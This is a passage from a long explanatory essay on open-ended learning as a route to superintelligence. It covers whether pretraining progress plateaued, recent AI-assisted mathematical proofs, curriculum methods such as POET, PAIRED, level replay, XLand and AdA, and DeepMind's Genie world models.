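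They also differ over who sets the goals. Silver and Sutton sketch a scheme in which a user states a goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network turns it into a reward by combining signals such as heart rate and hours of sleep. The user's later feedback corrects the network. Such an agent could become extremely good at what its users want without posing a problem of its own. The scheme also doesn't require people to understand how the agent succeeds. Silver and Sutton expect that more efficient forms of thought than human language exist, and they warn that systems using them may be harder to interpret. Their thesis therefore supports the method that Hughes and colleagues recommend more than it supports that group's claim about what every ASI must be like.

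Silver has kept making the case in public. According to Physics World, he told the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that giving a machine existing human knowledge doesn't explain how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

The practical obstacle is finding a reward. Silver and Sutton list dozens of signals available in the world, from profits to crop yields, but an office assistant that has rewritten a proposal receives no signal of whether the new version is better. *Echo* (2026) describes this as the absence of an automatic oracle, meaning that the agent gathers plenty of experience but has no programmatic way to judge it. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) observes that developers therefore still trained most language agents on examples curated by experts. It proposes letting agents learn, without any reward, from the states their actions lead to. AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics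 and programming partly because a machine can check much of the work in seconds, whereas a drug trial takes years.

### Did scaling plateau?

Hughes and colleagues believed that the gains foundation models made "by scaling alone", on passive data, would soon plateau and would not be enough to reach ASI.

For a while they seemed to be right. By the end of 2024 many people were saying that scaling had hit a wall. In a passage that Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark agreed only that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had, and added that developers could now also scale the computation a model uses for each answer. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) noted that Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 did not seem qualitatively much better than models trained with far less computation, although they had the largest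 known runs of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Most reports attributed this to a shortage of good data, but the results would have looked the same if training on more good data brought little improvement. OpenAI had also probably not used reinforcement learning effectively on GPT-4.5.

OpenAI published better evidence in November 2026, when it released measurements of its models after pretraining alone. It measured log-perplexity, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token (a word or part of a word), averaged over the text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower is better. OpenAI tested the models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The log-perplexities below come from *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news,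 2026), and the last column converts them into the typical probability, a geometric mean, that the model gave to the correct next token.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% |

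The measurements do show something like a plateau. GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 but was little better at prediction (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. Then pretraining began to improve again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for the evaluation group METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

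LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the recent pace in *gw's Shortform*. gw writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and caught up. The recent pace would then be a one-off, but that would hardly support the forecast, because the earlier plateau would have been caused by one company's engineering trouble and not by a limit of passive data.

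The measurements may also mislead. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the bend in the curve is an artifact and that OpenAI admits the set of test files is small, though the blog's author doubts that this explains the bend. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the scores. Two broader indexes of capability show no matching break in 2026. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

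Hughes and colleagues could better defend their forecast by pointing to the words "by scaling alone". A METR researcher quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, speaking personally, thinks that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computation more efficiently rather than using more of it. Perplexity scores also don't show what a model was trained on. If the newer models learned partly from text that earlier models had generated and checked, their data was no longer passive. Still, the forecast described 2024 and 2025 well but 2026 badly. The levelling-off ended less than two years after the paper appeared, while models were still initially trained to predict a corpus.

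The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures combined, but a fourth measure showed no acceleration. Developers had also begun to spend more computation on each answer at about the same time, so the analysis doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone caused the faster progress.

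In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with research, but it might instead be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier.

One can roughly separate the two sources of progress by comparing models whose pretraining is equally good. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026) makes this comparison for reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same log-perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of these downloadable models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading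 companies' closed models. If it does, neither pretraining nor the later stages alone can account for recent progress.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, nevertheless thinks pretraining matters most. He writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the intelligence comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus, and that the other methods mostly harness it. Silver and Sutton instead treat human data as the starting point and expect most of the ability to come from experience. Ivanov's estimate doesn't show who is right, because reinforcement learning might achieve very little on a weak predictor, and a strong predictor might show only part of its ability without reinforcement learning.

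Log-perplexity is an indirect test of open-endedness. In the terms of the 2024 definition, the model is the observer and the artifacts are human-written code. A falling score means the model has become better at predicting what people write, but it doesn't measure whether people can predict what the model will produce.

### Problems that people set

Mathematics offers a more direct test. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published that month in the newsletter Understanding AI. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he says Claude far outpaced him near the end (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann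 Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof could not have been in Claude's training data because it did not yet exist.

The result can still count as open-ended even though a person set the problem. People invented Go and decided what counts as winning, yet Hughes and colleagues treat AlphaGo as a model case of open-endedness. They suggest that its discoveries are novel and learnable to people largely because people invented the game. Similarly, choosing a famous conjecture guarantees that a proof will interest mathematicians, which an unguided search through all possible theorems would not.

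A single proof can't be open-ended, though, since the definition applies to a sequence. In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence also used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem in quantum computing, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). These results came from different systems within a few weeks, too short a time to tell whether the novelty will last. They also depend on problems that people posed over generations, and a system that only solved existing problems would eventually run out. Mathematicians currently add new problems,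 so mathematicians and AI together may form an open-ended system even if the AI alone does not.

The proofs also differ in how easy they are to learn from. Alpöge's first version ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The check establishes that the proof is correct, but a reader could accept the result without understanding why it holds. A version of 76,000 lines followed within a week, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Even that is far more than most mathematicians would read. By contrast, human experts have gone through the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture and understood it, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis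 Conjecture proved!* (2026). By the 2024 definition, such understanding matters as much as the theorem if it makes later results easier to anticipate.

This evidence gives Hughes and colleagues a good deal of support. AI has moved beyond human knowledge first in mathematics, where it can test its conjectures easily, and it did so after developers added reinforcement learning to pretraining. A system that stopped making discoveries after one great proof would hardly be superintelligent. If open-ended training means any process in which a model generates attempts, checks them and learns from the results, then Hughes and colleagues gave sound advice that most of the industry followed.

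A sceptic can accept all these facts and still reject the stronger claim. People chose the targets and the standard of proof, and better prediction of human text helped make the solutions possible. None of the results required an AI system to invent its own curriculum or decide what was worth knowing. According to Air Street Press, Hughes suggested in the 2025 talk that the bottleneck may have moved from answering questions to asking the right ones. The proofs don't test that suggestion. A better test would be whether AI systems can pose new conjectures, develop theories around them and attract mathematicians who had no previous interest in the subject.

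## How do agents learn from tasks that a system makes for itself?

For years, researchers have trained agents on tasks that the training system creates or selects, mostly in games and simulated worlds. The mathematical proofs of late 2026, by contrast, answered questions that people had posed. When the system sets the tasks, the hard part is finding ones that the agent can't do yet but could soon learn.

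Self-play solves this problem within a single game. When AlphaGo plays against itself, its opponent is always about as strong as it is, so the task gets harder as AlphaGo improves. Hughes and colleagues treat the successive versions of AlphaGo as the artifacts it produces. These are novel to experts because they win with moves that professionals would rarely play. They are learnable because people who study AlphaGo's play win more often against it. But the game never changes, which Clune saw as the limit of self-play.

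### POET's obstacle courses

POET, which Clune and his colleagues built at Uber, changes the environment instead of the opponent. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tested it on a simulated two-legged robot that walks across a two-dimensional landscape. A separate neural network learns to steer the robot over each obstacle course. The robot earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when the robot reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

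POET copies a course once the course's network scores at least 200, and creates as many as 512 altered copies at a time. It discards copies that are too hard (a score below 50) or too easy (above 300), and gives priority to the most novel of the rest. Once there are more than 20 active courses, it removes the oldest. POET also periodically tries the networks on one another's courses, and replaces a course's network if another does better.

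In about half of these transfer rounds, POET replaced a course's network with a better one. In one case, the network on the flat course had learned to move forward in a crouch. Its copy on a course with small stumps kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright network back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The crouching network reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

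Wang and colleagues then took courses that POET had generated and solved, and trained new networks directly on them with the same optimisation algorithm. On courses with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps, the best of five attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6 respectively, far below the 230 needed. The robots had learned to walk up to a difficult obstacle and stop, because falling carried a 100-point penalty. As in Lehman and Stanley's maze, optimising for the score had led the search away from the solution.

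A gradual curriculum did better. It began with flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step towards the target course, using as much computation as POET had. Agents trained this way often solved courses in the easiest of three difficulty classes but fell well short in the other two. POET also depended on transfer, and solved no course in the hardest class without it.

The comparison favours POET in one respect, because the targets were courses that POET had already solved and only the other methods could fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. Their experiment shows that detours can lead to skills that direct training misses, but it doesn't show that POET is the best way to learn a particular task. POET also needed a lot of computation, with each of the main runs taking about ten days on 256 processor cores. *Enhanced POET*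 (2020), a follow-up, concedes that the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation.

### Regret as a measure of useful difficulty

The limits of 50 and 300 points suit one robot and one scoring scheme. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) objected that POET wastes computation by creating many environments and discarding those that fail a hand-picked threshold. They wanted an algorithm to learn the right difficulty. In what they called unsupervised environment design, a developer supplies an environment with some settings left open, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm fills them in to suit the agent's progress. Each complete choice of settings is called a level.

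Two simple approaches fail. Placing walls at random seldom produces anything like a maze. An adversary, a second program that builds levels and earns a reward when the agent fails, learns to wall off the goal completely.

Their method, PAIRED, rewards the adversary for regret instead. Regret is the gap between the best achievable score on a level and the score the agent gets:

regret = U(π*) − U(π)

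Here U is the expected score on that level, π is the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions) and π* is the best possible policy. Nobody knows the best policy for a newly built level, so PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, and uses its score as an estimate of the best policy's score. The adversary and the antagonist learn to widen the gap between the two agents' scores, while the protagonist, the agent the developer cares about, learns to close it.

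| Level (invented scores) | Antagonist's score | Protagonist's score | Adversary's reward under PAIRED | Adversary's reward for failure alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial: goal beside the start | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Impossible: goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful: maze the antagonist can solve | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

An adversary rewarded only when the agent fails does best with the impossible level. Under PAIRED, the adversary gets a reward of 0.7 for the useful maze and zero for either the trivial or the impossible level.

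Rewarding the adversary for regret also encourages it to build the easiest level that the protagonist can't solve. Suppose faster solutions score higher, so the antagonist gets 0.9 on a short maze and 0.6 on a long one, while the protagonist gets 0 on both. The adversary then gets a higher reward for building the short maze. Once the protagonist masters that maze, the reward disappears and the adversary has to build something harder.

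Dennis and colleagues also proved that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist jointly give their best response to the protagonist, the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy. Such a policy keeps its largest regret on any level as small as possible. If success and failure are clearly separate, and some single policy succeeds on every solvable level, the protagonist will also succeed on all of them. Because of this property, researchers later became interested in regret as protection against goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation.

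However, training several agents against one another may never reach that equilibrium, and the antagonist is only a substitute for the best policy. If a maze is solvable but too hard for both agents, both score 0, so its estimated regret is 0, the same as for an impossible maze, although its true regret is large.

In the experiments, only PAIRED kept producing longer mazes that its agents could solve. The researchers then tested the agents on two difficult human-designed layouts, Labyrinth and Maze. PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40 per cent of trials on Labyrinth and 18 per cent on Maze. Agents trained against the adversary rewarded for their failure managed 10 per cent and 0, and those trained on random levels never succeeded on either. PAIRED agents clearly did better, but they still failed most of the time, and each figure comes from only 50 trials.

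### Replaying levels instead of building them

Another method needs less computation: it generates levels at random and returns to the useful ones. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) notes that many random levels contribute little to learning. For this reason, *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) scores every level the agent has visited. Before each training episode, the program randomly chooses between drawing a new level and replaying an old one.

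The program replays levels with higher scores more often. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes a version in which a level's weight depends on 1 divided by its rank. If the program has stored three levels and uses these weights directly, it replays them with probabilities of about 55, 27 and 18 per cent. It also gives extra probability to levels it has not visited for a long time.

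A simple choice of score is the temporal-difference error. As the agent acts, it keeps an estimate V of the reward it will still collect. After each step, the error is:

δ = r + V(next state) − V(current state)

where r is the reward it has just received. Large errors mean that the agent's estimates are still wrong, so it may have something to learn from the level. But a level with random rewards would also keep producing large errors after the agent had learned everything it could. The score can therefore fall into the same trap as a crude measure of novelty does with the noisy television.

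*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) points out that PAIRED can build new levels but adapts slowly, while replay adapts quickly but can choose only from levels it has already seen. The original replay method also lacked a guarantee like PAIRED's. The paper extends the theory to a modified version of replay and shows how to combine the two methods.

### XLand

DeepMind used a related idea on a much larger scale in XLand, described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021). Each task combines a three-dimensional world, a game and up to two other players. The game gives each player a goal made of simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere, or being near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent. A player earns a point for each time step in which its goal is satisfied, up to 900 in a two-minute episode.

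Before accepting a task for training, the system tried it ten times with the current agent and ten times with a control that acted at random. It accepted the task only if:

- the agent seldom got a high score, so the task was not too easy
- the agent usually beat the control, so the task was not too hard
- the control did badly, so luck was not enough

The system adjusted the exact limits during training. It trained several agents in parallel, each with its own limits, and replaced agents that fell behind with copies of better ones, whose limits it then changed slightly. This continued for five generations, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one. In the first two generations, the system encouraged exploration by rewarding agents for achieving their goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again.

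According to DeepMind, each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks. The best agent earned some reward on 95 per cent of the test tasks, and the rest were impossible even for people. Earning some reward is a low bar, because a single moment of success is enough, but on a set of tasks that people had designed, the agent's average score was provably at least 65 per cent of the best possible. It also coped with versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that it had not trained on.

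When Stooke and colleagues removed the filter that selected training tasks in a later-generation setup, the agent's score on its weaker tasks (the tenth percentile) fell by about 65 per cent. As the agents improved, the tasks that passed the filter came to have stronger opponents and more competitive games, although nobody had programmed the system to favour either.

In unfamiliar situations, the agents often moved objects around until they reached a rewarding state. DeepMind cautioned that many of these behaviours looked accidental, even though they occurred consistently.

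### AdA

The earlier XLand agents had to succeed at a new task without practice, but AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, gets several attempts and has to learn from them. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues trained it in a new version of XLand with rules for transforming objects (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come near each other. The agent can't always see the rules, and some destroy objects it needs, so it has to experiment carefully.

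During training, AdA had one to six attempts at each task. The world reset after each attempt, but AdA kept its memory, so it could use the first attempts to find the rules and the later ones to apply them. At test time, its network's weights stayed fixed, and all its learning happened in that memory. This approach is called meta-reinforcement learning because the training teaches the agent how to learn.

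The new format allows at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks. For the main experiment, the researchers combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to make a pool of 25 billion tasks. Most were too easy or too hard to be useful at any given time. To find useful ones, they tried a filter like the earlier one and a form of level replay that estimated regret from temporal-difference error. Both worked much better than choosing tasks at random, and replay worked best when the agent had many attempts. Replay used only the error from the last attempt at each task, because large errors in earlier attempts may just mean that the agent is exploring.

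The researchers compared AdA with 100 people on 30 new hand-designed tasks. The people first practised on 23 other tasks to learn the controls and the kinds of rules involved. Both scored higher with more attempts, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as the people did, though some players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. These results are the evidence that AdA adapts on a human timescale. That timescale covers only the minutes spent on a new task, not AdA's earlier training, which took 100 billion steps in similar worlds.

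In one task that AdA failed but people could solve, the player has to use one object as a tool to move another, which almost never happens in XLand. AdA also solved some tasks that people did not, probably because those tasks needed precise control.

Larger agents and larger task pools both helped:

| What the researchers varied | Range | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the agent's main network | 6 million to 265 million parameters | Higher, especially on harder tasks and with more attempts |
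| Number of tasks in the pool | 200 million to 25 billion | Higher, with a bigger gain for the larger network |

Bauer and colleagues take the second result as a sign that large networks overfit to a small pool, meaning they learn its particular tasks too closely. The 265-million-parameter network also did worse than one with 23 million parameters when it was trained from scratch. It did better only if it began by imitating a trained network of the smaller size.

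### Why more tasks of the same kind stop helping

Hughes and colleagues see AdA level off after about a month of training, and infer that with ten times as much computation it would almost certainly no longer be open-ended. But the AdA paper reports that the agent had not converged after about five weeks of training (one for the smaller network it imitated and four for AdA itself), and presents this as an advantage of open-ended learning.

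The two statements are compatible if AdA was still improving but more and more slowly, and the scaling experiments did show such a slowdown. But those experiments measured test scores, and nobody asked human observers to predict which skills AdA would acquire next, as the 2024 definition requires. The one-month figure is therefore an interpretation of the training results rather than a measurement of novelty.

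Hughes and colleagues blame the levelling-off on the size of AdA's network and the limited richness of its tasks. Developers can enlarge the network, but drawing more tasks from the same format won't help indefinitely. The 10⁴⁰ tasks in AdA's world all use walls, cubes, spheres and pyramids in three colours, and a few relations such as touching, holding and seeing, so none of them requires an agent to pour a liquid or read a map. Once an agent has learned how to discover rules of this kind, it gains less and less from more combinations.

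POET also has a limit, because its gaps and stumps have a maximum size. A robot that can cross every possible course has nothing left to learn. In practice, the robot's fixed body may stop its progress sooner, since no amount of training will get it across a gap wider than it can jump.

Programmers can extend a format, as DeepMind did when it added rules for transforming objects. But then people invent the new kinds of task, and the system only produces variations on them. This is why Clune wanted a format that could express any learning environment. Hughes and colleagues suggest using learned world models such as Genie, so that programmers would not have to list every object and rule. They propose combining these with learned reward models to produce a curriculum far broader than XLand's.

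A richer format makes it harder to choose the right task, however, and regret is still difficult to estimate. *TRACED* (2025) explains that the best policy is unknown in complex environments, so current methods approximate regret, for example with scores based on temporal-difference error. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) found that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels and that larger environments make the problem worse. Level builders like PAIRED's adversary also can't easily tell which of their choices mattered, because they place many objects but learn only at the end how useful the whole level was.

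Mead and colleagues gave the level builder more frequent feedback and used a new estimate of regret. Together, these changes consistently beat earlier methods, especially in larger environments. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) broadens the search by pairing levels with tasks instead of keeping the task fixed. Both approaches are still limited to possibilities that a developer has defined.

These results make AdA's success weaker evidence that the same approach would work in generated worlds. In AdA, a rough estimate of regret was enough to find useful tasks among 25 billion variations on a few rules. Useful tasks may be much rarer in a generator that can produce almost any scene, and the same estimate may not be enough to find them.

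## How does Genie generate worlds that can be played?

Genie is a family of Google DeepMind world models that generate an environment as video, frame by frame, in response to a player's actions. It is therefore much closer than XLand to the neural environment generator that Clune proposed in 2019. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) presented the first version in *Genie* in February, four months before the paper on open-endedness. Seven of that paper's eight authors worked on Genie, and Clune advised the project.

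The first Genie learned from videos of two-dimensional platform games, in which a character runs and jumps between ledges. The researchers searched public internet videos for keywords related to such games and collected 55 million 16-second clips, more than 200,000 hours of video. They filtered these down to 6.8 million clips, or about 30,000 hours. The clips are 160 by 90 pixels and run at 10 frames a second. They show what happened on the screen but not which buttons the players pressed.

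### The three parts of the first Genie

The model consists of three neural networks with 10.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which the paper rounds to 11 billion.

| Part | Parameters | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video tokenizer | 200 million | Frames of video | A short code for each frame |
| Latent action model | 300 million | Frames of video | One of 8 actions for each step between frames |
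| Dynamics model | 10.1 billion | The codes and actions so far | The code for the next frame |

The video tokenizer compresses each frame. It divides the frame into patches of 4 by 4 pixels, turns each patch into a list of 32 numbers, and replaces that list with the closest of 1,024 lists in a codebook. Each patch then becomes a single whole number, or token, which is the chosen list's position in the codebook. The paper's training figures imply 920 tokens per frame. These take up 9,200 bits, compared with about 346,000 for the uncompressed frame, so the dynamics model has far less to predict. A decoder turns the tokens back into a picture, and the tokenizer is trained to make the rebuilt video resemble the original.

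The latent action model works out what the player might have done. During training, its encoder sees all the frames up to now and also the next one. It has to summarise the change between them as one entry in a second codebook, which has only eight entries. Its decoder sees the earlier frames and the chosen entries, but not the next frame, and has to predict that frame. If xₜ is the frame at time t and aₜ is the action that follows it:

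aₜ = the codebook entry closest to Encoder(x₁, …, xₜ₊₁)

predicted xₜ₊₁ = Decoder(x₁, …, xₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

Suppose a character is standing beside a gap. In the next frame it might be in the air, further left or in the same place, and the earlier frames don't determine which. The decoder makes smaller errors if the encoder uses one entry for jumping, another for moving left and another for standing still.

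The small codebook is essential to this. A choice among eight entries carries only 3 bits, and each entry is reused across millions of different scenes, so it tends to stand for the same kind of change in all of them. With an unlimited codebook, the encoder could pass the decoder a compressed copy of the whole next frame, and the entries would be useless as controls. Eight actions are also few enough for a person to play with.

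The training doesn't identify which changes the player caused. A scrolling camera or a moving enemy also alters the picture, and an entry could come to represent that change instead of a player's action. Platform games probably suit the method well, because the player character's next move is usually the main thing the model can't predict from earlier frames.

The dynamics model generates the world. Bruce and colleagues trained the tokenizer first, then trained the dynamics model and the latent action model together. They hid between half and all of the tokens in the frames after the first, and the dynamics model learned to predict the correct tokens from the remaining tokens and the inferred actions.

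All three networks are transformers, the type of network that language models use. A standard transformer compares every token in a clip with every other token, which for 16 frames takes roughly 217 million comparisons in each layer of the dynamics model. Genie compares each token only with the others in its own frame and, in a separate step, with those at the same position in other frames. This takes roughly 14 million comparisons, and the difference grows with the length of the clip.

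### One step of play

At the start of play, the person replaces the latent action model. Only its codebook of eight actions remains in use. A step then goes as follows:

1. The player supplies an opening picture, and the tokenizer turns it into tokens.
2. The player chooses a number from 0 to 7, and the program looks up the matching action in the codebook.
3. The dynamics model receives the tokens and the action. It starts with a blank next frame and fills in the tokens over 25 rounds.
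4. The decoder turns the finished tokens into a picture and shows it to the player.
5. The program adds the new frame to the history, and the player chooses again.

The player doesn't know at first what each number does. Bruce and colleagues compare this to learning the buttons on a new controller. They found that a number's meaning stayed the same across different opening pictures. The dynamics model picks tokens partly at random, so the same action from the same picture can lead to different frames.

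The history holds only 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video, so a character who walks past a house and turns back two seconds later may find something else there. The model also ran at about one frame a second, so a second of video took around ten seconds to play. Bruce and colleagues list both as limits, and add that the model tends to generate unrealistic futures.

The researchers gave Genie starting pictures unlike its training videos, including photographs, children's sketches and images from a text-to-image model. In their examples, a character begins to move like one in a game, and the foreground often scrolls faster than the background, as it does in many platform games. The paper gives no success rate for such pictures.

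### Learning actions without labels

Earlier world models needed video paired with a record of the player's actions. Researchers can easily record both in a simulator they control, but internet videos rarely come with a log of key presses, and paying people to add one is expensive. VPT, an earlier method, used labelled recordings from human players to train a model that could then label other videos. Genie learns its controls without any labelled recordings, so any video in which something acts could in principle serve as training data.

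Bruce and colleagues trained dynamics models with 40 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and each increase in size lowered the final prediction error. Larger training batches also helped. Based on these results, they built the final model with 10.1 billion parameters and trained it on 942 billion tokens.

To check that the inferred actions control the video, the researchers generated one version of a clip using actions inferred from a real video and another using random actions. If the actions matter, the first version should resemble the real video more closely. The researchers scored each version's similarity to the real video after four frames, using a standard measure of picture similarity, and took the difference between the scores. On platform games, the difference was 1.91 when the action model worked from raw pixels and 1.33 when it worked from tokens. The tokenizer had apparently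 discarded some of the information about movement, so Genie's action model uses raw pixels.

The researchers also tested the latent actions on CoinRun, a platform game that Genie had almost certainly never seen. The latent action model labelled videos of an expert player, and a new agent learned to choose the same latent actions. The researchers then used a small set of recordings with real key presses to match the latent actions to keys. With 200 expert samples for this matching, the agent solved as many levels as one trained on the expert's real actions throughout. The agent did not practise in a world that Genie had generated.

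A separate 2.5-billion-parameter model learned from videos of robot arms, again without the recorded actions. Some of its latent actions consistently moved the arm up, down or left, and it reproduced how a bag of crisps deforms when the arm grips it. The method is therefore not limited to games, although here too, with the camera fixed, one thing (the arm) causes most of the change in the scene.

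Real action labels still have an advantage where they exist. *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024) describes GenieRedux, a reimplementation of Genie by researchers outside DeepMind. One variant infers actions as Genie does, while another receives the agent's real actions, which are easy to record in a simulator, and so avoids errors from the action model. An inferred action is at best as good as a correct record, so the case for latent actions depends on the amount of unlabelled video.

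### Genie 2

The later versions generate three-dimensional worlds and are much faster, but DeepMind has published far less about how they work. The table gives the figures DeepMind has released, except for part of the Genie 4 row, which comes from press reports.

| Version | Announced | Controls | Picture | How long a world lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | February 2024 | 8 learned actions | 160 by 90 pixels, about 1 frame a second | Memory of 16 frames |
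| Genie 2 | December 2024 | Keyboard and mouse | Real time only at reduced quality | Up to a minute, mostly 10 to 20 seconds |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | Navigation, events by text | 720p, 24 frames a second | A few minutes |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | Navigation, live changes by text | 720p, with sound | About one minute or two, depending on the source |

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that turns a single picture into a three-dimensional world. In most of the examples, an image generator made the picture from a written description. The player can walk, swim, drive or fly, in first-person or third-person view. The model simulates water, smoke and gravity, and doors open and balloons burst when a character acts on them. It can also correctly render parts of the scene that return to view, which the first Genie could do for less than two seconds.

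Genie 2 generates frames by diffusion, which means that it starts with random noise and removes the noise in steps until a picture remains. It does this on a compressed version of the frame, as the first Genie did with tokens. A large transformer predicts each new frame from the earlier ones and the latest action. To make the model respond more reliably to the controls, the team used classifier-free guidance. In its usual form, this method makes one prediction with the action and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

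guided prediction = p(no action) + w · [p(action) − p(no action)]

With w = 1, the result is the ordinary prediction for that action. A larger w increases how much the action changes the prediction, so a key press has a stronger effect.

The videos in the announcement came from the full model, which was too slow to play in real time. The team also made a faster, lower-quality version by distillation, in which a model that needs less computation is trained to imitate one that needs more. DeepMind didn't explain in the announcement how Genie 2 learned what each key does, or whether its training videos came with recorded actions. *Game Worlds on Tap*, a news item from deeplearning.ai, also notes that the developers did not reveal how they built the model. DeepMind has published a way of learning controls from unlabelled video, but it is unclear how much the later versions depend on it.

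The announcement also includes failures. In one, a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing. In another, a character who should be snowboarding does parkour. Parker-Holder and colleagues wrote that both the worlds and the agents in them had substantial room for improvement.

### Genie 3

Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced Genie 3 on 5 August 2025. It was the first version of Genie to combine real-time play with a detailed picture. At 24 frames a second, the model has about 42 milliseconds to generate each frame, and a 720p frame has 64 times as many pixels as one from the original Genie.

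Genie 3 generates each frame using only the description of the world, the player's actions and the frames it has already generated. A conventional game keeps a record of where everything is, and a program called a game engine draws the scene from it. Genie has no such engine, as its two leaders explain in Google's *Ask a Techspert*. Genie 3 also works without the explicit three-dimensional model that some other methods for generating scenes, such as NeRFs and Gaussian splatting, rely on. If a player returns to a house after a minute, Genie 3 has to use the frames from a minute ago to draw the house again, and it has to do this many times a second.

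Consistency is difficult because each frame depends on earlier generated frames, so small errors can build up. Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes and that the model's visual memory extends back up to one minute. That is 1,440 frames, compared with 16 in the first Genie. Because the memory is shorter than the period of consistency, a world can look plausible for three minutes even if the player returns to a place last seen two minutes ago and finds it changed.

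DeepMind calls the consistency emergent, meaning it arose from training without a component designed to provide it. In its announcement, DeepMind explains that Genie 3 generates one frame at a time from a growing history, but gives no parameter count, training data or network design, so outside researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from more data, a larger model or a better method.

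Users can also change a Genie 3 world while it is running by typing an instruction, such as to start a storm or add a character. The model then includes the change in the following frames. DeepMind calls these changes promptable world events. They could let an agent face the same situation with and without an unexpected change. In the open-ended systems described earlier, a program had to set such variations before an episode began.

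Parker-Holder and Fruchter list five limits:

- An agent can perform only a limited range of actions itself. The text events allow much more, but the agent doesn't necessarily cause them.
- The model can't accurately simulate complex interactions between several independent agents.
- It can't reproduce real places with perfect geographic accuracy.
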